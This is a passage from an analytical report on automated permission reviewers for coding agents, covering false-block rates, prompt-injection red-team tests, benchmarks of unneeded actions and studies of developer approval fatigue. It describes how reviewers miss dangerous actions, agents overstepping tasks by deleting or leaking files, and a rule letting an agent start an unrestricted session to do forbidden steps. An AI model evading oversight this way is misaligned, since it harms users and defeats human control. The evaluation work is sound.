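False blocks also add up over a session. If errors are independent and each legitimate action has a probability f of being blocked, the chance of at least one false block in n legitimate actions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.004, that is about 33% for 100 reviewed actions. The chance would be higher if many of Anthropic's 10,000 actions never needed review, because the 40 false blocks would then be a larger share of the reviewed actions.

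Errors probably aren't independent, because an agent tends to repeat similar commands within a project, and a reviewer that misjudges one will likely misjudge the next. False blocks would therefore be concentrated in fewer sessions. Auto mode returns approval to the developer after three blocks in a row. If errors were independent, all three actions in a sequence of three legitimate ones would be blocked about once in 16 million sequences, so a developer who reaches this limit during legitimate work was probably blocked three times by the same misjudgment.

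Anthropic reported in its August announcement that about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto included a block, and offered this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of a block even if every action is legitimate. Someone would have to examine the blocks at Gusto to know whether they were useful.

### Error rates when the request is ambiguous

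Less than two weeks after auto mode's release, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) published the first independent test of it, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for DevOps work (running and maintaining software systems). Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear, as a request to "clean up old branches" would. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct one.

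Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project folder, which the reviewer does not check. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

It blocked about 30% of dangerous actions and about 32% of legitimate ones. A reviewer that blocked 30% of actions at random would have done about as well. When r and f are equal, the formula above reduces to p, so a block is no evidence that the action was dangerous.

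Ji and colleagues stress that their test doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose requests that are hard to interpret, whereas most everyday actions are easy. The test environment also contributed to the result. In the clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions, agents edited state files directly when the command-line tool they expected wasn't available. A developer who gives precise instructions will probably see a false-block rate closer to 0.4% than to 32%.

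Wu and colleagues found a similar result for two other reviewing models in experiments where the harm was hidden inside a tool. TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the same command in 8.8% of their safe versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B blocked nothing in either group, so its false-block rate was 0%, but 67.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

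Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checking whether the reviewer caught them. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings.

Apollo repeated the test with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more informative because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the shared attacks.

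The 7% comes from attacks that Anthropic says were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also describes the pilot's goal as developing a method for such tests. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of another set of dangerous commands.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking data, committing financial fraud or giving away a password.

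| | Successful attacks with automated review | Successful attacks with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the experiment can't measure how many attacks the reviewer would catch if an agent fell for them. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying models. Codex's figures are more informative about the safety layer. Successful attacks fell by about two thirds with Auto-review on, though the sandbox, which Full Access removes, may account for some of that drop.

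The comparison has further limits. Trajectory Labs used its own software to connect both agents to a browser, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a lower one. It developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the attacks were new to all the tested models, but attacks developed against a GPT model might have produced different results. The test also predates the new version of Auto-review.

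Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as 0.4% at 95% confidence, assuming all the attempts were independent. Ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, though, and counting each scenario only once raises the limit to about 4%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs didn't try.

Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of the result. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection, had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger claims works 80% of the time.

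Anthropic's account of the Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests gives no false-block rates, so readers can't tell whether the strengthened reviewer got better at recognising attacks or simply blocked more actions.

### How much a reviewer would allow if the agent asked

The results of tests with attacks depend on what the agent tries. If an agent ignores an injected instruction, the reviewer never has to judge the action, and the safety layer gets credit for a decision it didn't make. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving the reviewer actions to judge that the agent would not have chosen itself.

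The researchers started from the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, messaging, travel and office work. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. For each task, they generated actions the task didn't need, such as checking the account balance or redirecting a different payment to a stranger. They then recorded which of these actions each safety system would allow.

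Their main score weights these unneeded actions by harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. The score is the total weight of the unneeded actions the system allows, divided by the total weight of all of them. Suppose a task comes with ten unneeded reads and one unneeded payment to a stranger, a total weight of 37. A system that allows all the reads but blocks the payment scores 10/37, or 27%, while one that does the reverse scores 27/37, or 73%.

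They measured auto mode and four other systems. In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 either judged each action or wrote the policy or program that the system enforced. The middle column counts actions that the agent was entitled to take for its task, so each refusal in that column is a kind of false block.

| | Unneeded actions allowed, weighted by harm | Entitled actions refused | Change in tasks completed |
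|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | −3.4 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 5.4% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 32.3% | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 13.3% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 29.4% | −35.1 points |

Auto mode refused the fewest actions that the agent was entitled to take, but it also allowed the most that the task didn't need. Some of this is the usual trade-off between refusing too much and allowing too much, but Progent allowed only about a third as much unneeded action by weight, and the agent still completed as many tasks as it did without Progent. Progent writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task and narrows the list as results come in. However, the agent tested with auto mode used a newer Claude model than the one tested with Progent.

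An unneeded action isn't necessarily dangerous. Checking a bank balance during the rent task breaks the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs, but few users would want it blocked. Auto mode was designed to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, not to enforce that principle, and the results partly reflect this. When Sharma and colleagues counted all unneeded actions equally, auto mode allowed 54% of them, so it was stricter with the harmful ones. Even so, it would have allowed every action needed for 74 of the 581 attacks they could test.

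These were not coding tasks. Auto mode can't run outside Claude Code, so the researchers used the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) to tell it to propose each action. The agent sometimes declined, so the reviewer never saw those actions. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as the user's permission.

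They also ran the same test three times, and 4% to 5% of auto mode's decisions changed between runs. A small part of its error rate is therefore probably due to chance, and a blocked action might pass on a second attempt.

### Reducing false blocks without adding misses

The simplest way to reduce misses is to send doubtful cases to a person, but this causes more interruptions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a model to sort an agent's tools into categories, so that a user could forbid a whole category with one rule. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools in forbidden categories and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the system asked the user about every tool the model was unsure of, the share of forbidden tools that could pass without review fell to 11%, but needless prompts rose from 4% to 7%.

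This approach also depends on the model's confidence scores being low when its labels are unreliable. The researchers picked ten difficult tools and had the model classify each one ten times. Five received inconsistent action labels, and some of those five still had confidence scores high enough that the user would not be asked.

Clearer rules may reduce both errors at once. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested this with decision models, which return a probability for each question without writing any text. Beno works for Agent Approve, which sells a policy engine for coding agents and used the study to help choose the models for its product.

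The test set contained 2,643 synthetic actions, including harmless ones made to resemble hazards, such as a trial run of a deletion or a file moved to the trash. Each model judged every action against 23 rules for dangerous behaviour. In one condition each rule was a single sentence, and in the other it also had written examples of what it does and doesn't cover.

With the examples, the model Jev 1.14 interrupted 12 of 252 harmless actions (4.8%), down from 77 (30.6%) without them, and its detection of rule violations rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. All 23 models in the comparison detected more violations with the examples, and 22 of them interrupted fewer harmless actions. On 60 harmless actions from scenarios written later, Jev's interruptions fell from 15 to 4.

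The number of rules partly explains why the single-sentence version interrupted so often. When a rule didn't apply, Jev applied it anyway only 2.5% of the time, but it checked every action against 23 rules, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt the action. A vendor that reports errors per rule can therefore make its reviewer look much less intrusive than it is.

The examples seem to help by showing where each rule stops applying. When Beno replaced the names of specific commands and tools with general descriptions, the ten strongest models detected almost as many violations as before. Three strong models also kept most of the gain when ordinary paragraphs replaced the lists of examples. This suggests a company can reduce false blocks by describing its exceptions carefully, even if it can't list every command.

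Better rules didn't help when part of the action was missing. When Beno cut long actions off after 16 kilobytes, the share of violations detected fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of the 21 models tested, though only 20 actions were long enough to be included.

The size of the improvement depends partly on how Beno built the test. AI models wrote and labelled the actions using a detailed rulebook, and the examples drew on the same rulebook. Some of the "errors" under the one-sentence rules may therefore have been reasonable readings of a vague rule. The 4.8% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4%, since many of Beno's harmless actions were meant to look suspicious. In the main test, the models saw only the proposed action, not the developer's request, so the gains are in recognising what an action does. Beno leaves open how much seeing the request would help.

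## How developers respond when asked to approve actions themselves

An automated reviewer replaces a human one, so its error rates are hard to judge without knowing the human's. Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions, which may be worse than a developer who reads every command would do. Few developers seem to read every command, though the evidence is weaker than the vendors' headline figures suggest.

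### What a high approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign of approval fatigue. A developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, usually in the middle of other work, and nearly all of them are harmless, so reading them closely rarely catches a problem. The rise is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted, and many users moved to auto mode between the two reports. The people still approving by hand in August may have had different habits.

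A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%, while one who approves everything unread would approve 100%. On the same assumption, most of the 3% of prompts that users reject are not dangerous. A developer might refuse a command because it is slow, or because they have changed their mind about the task.

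Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic infers that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but plans are also easier to disagree with, because they describe the intended work in ordinary prose and a developer may reject one simply because they prefer another design. The 39% rate suggests that users push back when they can judge what they are reading, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they would catch.

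### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

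The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught nearly everything that the testers caught. Adding the testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943, or 89.6%. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed and 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that auto mode missed may have looked more harmless to people too.

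Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, because those who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue within the session can explain only part of the high approval rate, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

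The testers weren't working on their own code. Nobody loses anything if an agent wipes a test environment, so a tester who realised this had little reason to refuse. A developer whose agent can reach a production database might check commands more carefully. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the testers still missed most of the commands. The testers' lack of any stake in the code seems the more serious problem for applying the 13.6% to developers at work.

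The experiment also came from the vendor, which published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, either. A tester who refused every prompt would have caught all the dangerous commands, so the comparison covers dangerous commands that were approved but not harmless ones that were refused.

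In two other studies, people caught a far larger share of bad requests, but those requests were also far more common. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or reject each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants stopped these actions 59.6% of the time.

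Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Neither study tested developers on shell commands, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 13.6% figure. But they suggest that people can review better than Anthropic's testers did when reviewing is their whole task and unsafe requests are frequent, two conditions that an ordinary coding session lacks.

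### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured severity, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a production database and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

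At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so the gap could come entirely from a difference in how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose developers ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 6 in each caused serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode.

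Developers also chose their own mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default in May and June, and those who switched it on may have had different tasks or less access to production systems. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the grading model could identify which mode a session had used, or whether people checked its grades. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, and the experiment makes it fairly likely that auto mode outperforms inattentive approval. But these figures can't be used to calculate how much harm a developer would avoid by switching.

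### How developers escape the prompts

A developer who is tired of prompts can write an allow rule, click "don't ask again", or switch to the bypass mode. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. As many as 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the bypass mode. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

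The 62% includes both developers who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command and developers who work in bypass mode every day, though these habits carry very different risks.

The allow rules are more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright, and that another 43% cover an interpreter such as Python or Node, which has nearly the same effect. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything through. In the second, about half did, which is still roughly a quarter of all users. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

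Codex users also write broad rules, and Trębacz and colleagues report that some approve commands they don't fully understand. The researchers attribute this partly to a lack of expertise, which fewer prompts wouldn't fix. One configuration file they found always allowed a command that starts another Codex session with its safeguards off. An agent under that rule could use the unrestricted session to carry out any step it was forbidden to take itself.

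Because of these habits, the 97% approval rate covers only the actions that no rule or mode had already allowed. A developer who has allowed all Python commands, for example, never sees a prompt for one. People therefore consider only some of an agent's actions before they run, and neither vendor reports what share.

### How developers say they decide

Two independent studies from autumn 2026 asked developers about their habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default.

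Most developers check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when a request is unexpected (63.6%). Attention falls with familiarity, and a third admitted that they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees relax when the agent works in a sandbox. Deadlines also affect how carefully developers check. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they tested the code and shipped it without reading any of it.

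So developers choose which requests to check closely, rather than simply becoming less attentive. This is reasonable if they can recognise a risky request at a glance, but risky ones don't always look unusual.

Many respondents also said they would never allow access to sensitive data (61.7%), access to email or other personal information (58.9%) or root access, which gives full control of the machine (56.1%). A broad allow rule can undo such a limit without the developer noticing. For example, if a developer has allowed every Python command, a Python script can read a file of passwords without triggering a prompt. Salerno and colleagues surveyed a different group of people from those in Anthropic's usage data, but both groups are large enough that some overlap is likely.

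For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues, a different team from the one that built CAPER, surveyed 203 developers in August and September about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) said they often did so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet or external tools, which again suggests that developers review some actions more closely than others.

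Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully. Among those who closely checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a code reviewer looks at a finished change and can return to it later, while someone approving a command has to predict, in the middle of a task, what it will do. Some of the effects, such as a leaked password, never appear in the code.

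Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Experienced users may instead watch the agent's output and interrupt it when something goes wrong, as 57% of all respondents said they do, so the association doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

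Wu and colleagues warn against treating every quick approval as a mistake, since a glance may be enough for a familiar or low-risk command. They didn't ask about allow rules, so they can't tell which participants see few prompts and which see many. To remove careless and fraudulent answers, they discarded 251 responses completed too quickly, more than they kept. The main results were in the same direction in both recruitment channels.

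Both studies relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour. People probably overstate how carefully they read, as Salerno and colleagues suspect, so inattentive approvals may be more common than either survey found.

### What happened before files were lost

Reports of damage show where approval failed, regardless of what developers say about their habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. More than half involved Claude Code (97) or Codex (61). Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm someone had suffered, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

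Among the incidents and attacks with a clear outcome, 40% caused unrecoverable harm, and 42% affected something outside the project folder, such as personal documents or system files.

The user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the agent was running with automatic approval. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't make the command's effect clear. These counts add up to 111, so six reports must fall into both groups.

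The 80 reports don't prove that automatic approval makes damage more likely. Nobody knows how many developers used it without trouble, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session in which nothing went wrong. All the reports also date from before auto mode was widely available, so they provide little evidence about sessions in which a model reviews the actions.

Even a fully attentive developer could approve one of the 31 uninformative prompts without knowing what they had permitted, so fatigue is not the only problem. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex displayed a dense line of shell code. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command it used, which can change any file the agent has permission to write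 to.

Zhong and colleagues also built YoloFS, the undo system that CAPER's developers compared with their own, so they had a reason to emphasise missing information. Their examples are still convincing, and automated reviewers face the same lack of information, as the "make clean" example showed.

### What developers say they lack

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done, 56.1% wanted finer control over what it may do or use, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. The researchers recommend that prompts also show whether an action can be undone, since people judged a deletion differently when they had a backup.

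Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% asked for clear limits on the agent, a view of what it does and why, or a way to reverse its mistakes. Only 20% of all respondents currently log or audit the agent's actions.

Refusing a request can leave a developer uncertain. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in a different way. The developer couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. A developer who refuses may mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all", and an ordinary prompt offers one button for both.

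Developers may not read the extra information they are shown. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip the agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overwhelmed by the amount of it. Hossain and colleagues measured the trade-off between informing users and overloading them by giving each of four groups a different approval prompt. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal that the file contains the raw invoices.

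| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

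Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The participants were volunteers from social media communities, and the tasks involved email, documents and purchasing.

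*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested whether people could avoid some of this reading by setting rules in advance. Its 35 rule-setters each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They then approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because the rule-setters saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask", and some of them weren't randomly assigned to that group. Still, setting rules gave them no extra protection. Learning the rules from past approvals would be riskier, since Salerno and colleagues found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference.

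Better prompts are therefore practical only if there are few of them. Reviewing the 720 actions that needed approval in Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot would take a developer more than six and a half hours at 33 seconds each. With Auto-review on, Codex stopped to ask the user only three times, which would take less than two minutes at the same pace.

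## How wrongful blocks affect developers' trust

When an automated reviewer is on, developers see few approval prompts, so much of what they see of the safety layer is its blocks. If many of those blocks are wrong, developers may stop taking them seriously or switch the reviewer off. Researchers have studied this reaction for decades among pilots, plant operators and doctors, but have barely begun to study it among users of coding agents.

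### Why false alarms lead to disuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley discussed misuse (too much reliance), disuse (too little reliance) and abuse, in which designers or managers automate a task without enough regard for how this affects the people doing the work. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rarely the danger occurs, and when it is rare, most warnings from even an accurate alarm are false.

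People sometimes silence such an alarm. In January 1987, a Conrail locomotive ran past a stop signal near Baltimore into the path of an Amtrak train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had muted a warning whistle in the locomotive's cab with tape. Similarly, a developer who turns off a reviewer because of its wrongful blocks also loses the correct blocks it would have made.

Trust can also go wrong in subtler ways than disuse, which Lee and See describe using two properties besides calibration, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of ability. When it is poor, developers trust a much better reviewer only slightly more. Specificity is how closely trust follows the performance of one part of a system, or changes in that performance over time. A developer's trust has low specificity if they see the reviewer misjudge a harmless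 push and conclude that it must also be bad at spotting leaked passwords.

Some of Anthropic's customers describe trusting auto mode for some tasks but not others. For *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies. Chad Kunsman of Gusto, which sells software to small businesses, prefers auto mode for everyday work but switches it off and checks every call by hand when a session can change production systems. Kai Zhou of Nuro, a self-driving technology company, writes all his code in auto mode but switches to manual approval when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Anthropic selected these customers, so their habits may not be typical.

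Lee and See also distinguish three things that trust can rest on: a system's record (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers built it to do (purpose). A false block counts against the record, but a developer who understands the process may interpret the error more narrowly. For example, someone who knows that auto mode's reviewer can't see command output can blame a false block on that limitation and still trust the reviewer in other cases.

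*The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation also made students rely on the aid when it didn't deserve their trust.

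### Obeying alarms and relaxing when there are none

*Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting on a warning. Reliance means taking no precautions while the system gives no warning, a narrower definition than Lee and See's.

A developer complies with a block by accepting it and letting the agent look for another approach. A developer relies on the reviewer by leaving the agent unwatched as long as nothing is blocked. One would expect false blocks to weaken compliance, because they make blocks less credible, and misses to weaken reliance, because they make the absence of a block less reassuring.

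Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested whether the two effects are separate in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 undergraduates perform a tracking task, which demands constant attention, while monitoring a simulated system for failures. An automated aid warned of the failures. It was prone to false alarms for some students and to misses for others.

The aid prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than the aid prone to misses. It reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas the other appeared to reduce only reliance. People who had seen many false alarms therefore trusted the aid less even when it was silent. If developers react the same way, they will also doubt the approvals of a reviewer that blocks too much, even if it rarely misses anything.

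A study of 32 students in a simulator is limited evidence for that conclusion. The students' situation resembles that of a developer who writes code while an agent works in another window, but the students could ignore a false alarm and carry on. A block stops the agent's action until someone intervenes, so developers have to deal with it even if they no longer trust the blocks. This may make blocks more annoying than alarms and make developers more tempted to switch the reviewer off.

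People can keep responding to real alarms even when many alarms are false. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts that warned air traffic controllers of possible collisions. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert sounded.

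The controllers were watching the aircraft themselves, so they could check an alert against what they already knew. A developer who returns to a blocked command after an hour in a meeting has less knowledge to check the block against. False blocks probably damage trust less when the developer has been following the work, but the reviewer was supposed to spare developers from having to follow it.

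Developers also see an unrepresentative sample of the reviewer's errors. They may never notice an action the reviewer should have blocked if it causes no visible damage, or a block that the agent gets past by choosing another method. They mostly notice blocks that leave the agent stuck. These may be wrong more often than other blocks, because an agent that is correctly stopped from an overeager action can often complete the task with a narrower one, while there may be no substitute for an action that was exactly what the developer wanted.

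Suppose half of 100 blocks are false, and the agent finds another way after 80% of the correct blocks but only 40% of the false ones. The developer then has to deal with the remaining 10 correct blocks and 30 false ones, so 75% of the blocks they deal with are false, compared with 50% of all blocks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the figures needed to check whether this happens.

### Drug-safety alerts that clinicians override

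Hospitals have much longer experience with automated warnings that interrupt skilled people. When a clinician prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous interaction, and the clinician can usually override the warning. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed the research on these alerts and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of them (*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, 2006).

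A high override rate could mean that clinicians are careless or that the alerts are useless. To find out which, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) also judged whether the overrides were appropriate. Their study, *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, covered 157,483 alerts on about two million prescriptions.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
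|---|---|---|
| All types | 52.6% | 53% |
| Patient allergies | 77.4% | 92% |
| Doses and drugs for patients with poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. An override rate can't show whether an alert is useful, and the same applies to blocks by a coding agent's reviewer. If developers override most blocks on pushes and most blocks on deletions, one set may be useless and the other may be preventing serious damage.

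Inappropriate overrides can also do patients considerable harm, even where most overrides are justified. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overridden alerts and judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

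These studies don't prove that false alerts caused the inappropriate overrides. A clinician may override a kidney alert because earlier alerts were useless, because time is short, or because they disagree about the dose. To separate these causes, researchers would need to vary how many false alerts clinicians receive and see whether the clinicians' responses to correct alerts change.

### Google's limit on useless warnings

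Google faced a similar problem with static analysers, programs that look for likely mistakes in code without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that in 2009 the company asked its engineers to go through warnings from an analyser called FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were technically correct but not important enough to act on.

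Google therefore began to count "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see but take no positive action on, even if the warnings are accurate. A mistaken warning doesn't count if it still leads the developer to improve the code. This definition measures whether developers find the warnings useful, which probably matters more for trust than whether the warnings are technically correct.

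At Google, warnings shown during code review had to have an effective false-positive rate below 10%. Developers could click "Not useful" on a warning, and Google could disable an analyser that received too many of these clicks. The standard for checks that stop code from compiling was stricter, allowing no effective false positives. Developers can skip a poor suggestion in a review, but they must deal with a compiler error before they can continue.

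A reviewer's block is more like a compiler error than a suggestion, but auto mode would probably fail even the looser standard for suggestions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, Anthropic would have to cut auto mode's false blocks by a factor of about 40 to bring them below 10% of all blocks.

This doesn't necessarily mean that auto mode blocks too much. If an analyser misses a bug, a test or a colleague may still catch it, but if auto mode lets an agent delete a database, the data may be lost for good. Google also let the developer decide whether a warning was useful. That works less well for a security control, because a developer may dismiss a block that correctly stopped an agent from sending company code to a personal account. The reviewer still needs something like Google's feedback button, because without one a vendor can't easily tell which rules annoy developers for no benefit.

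### The July 2026 change to Codex's reviewer

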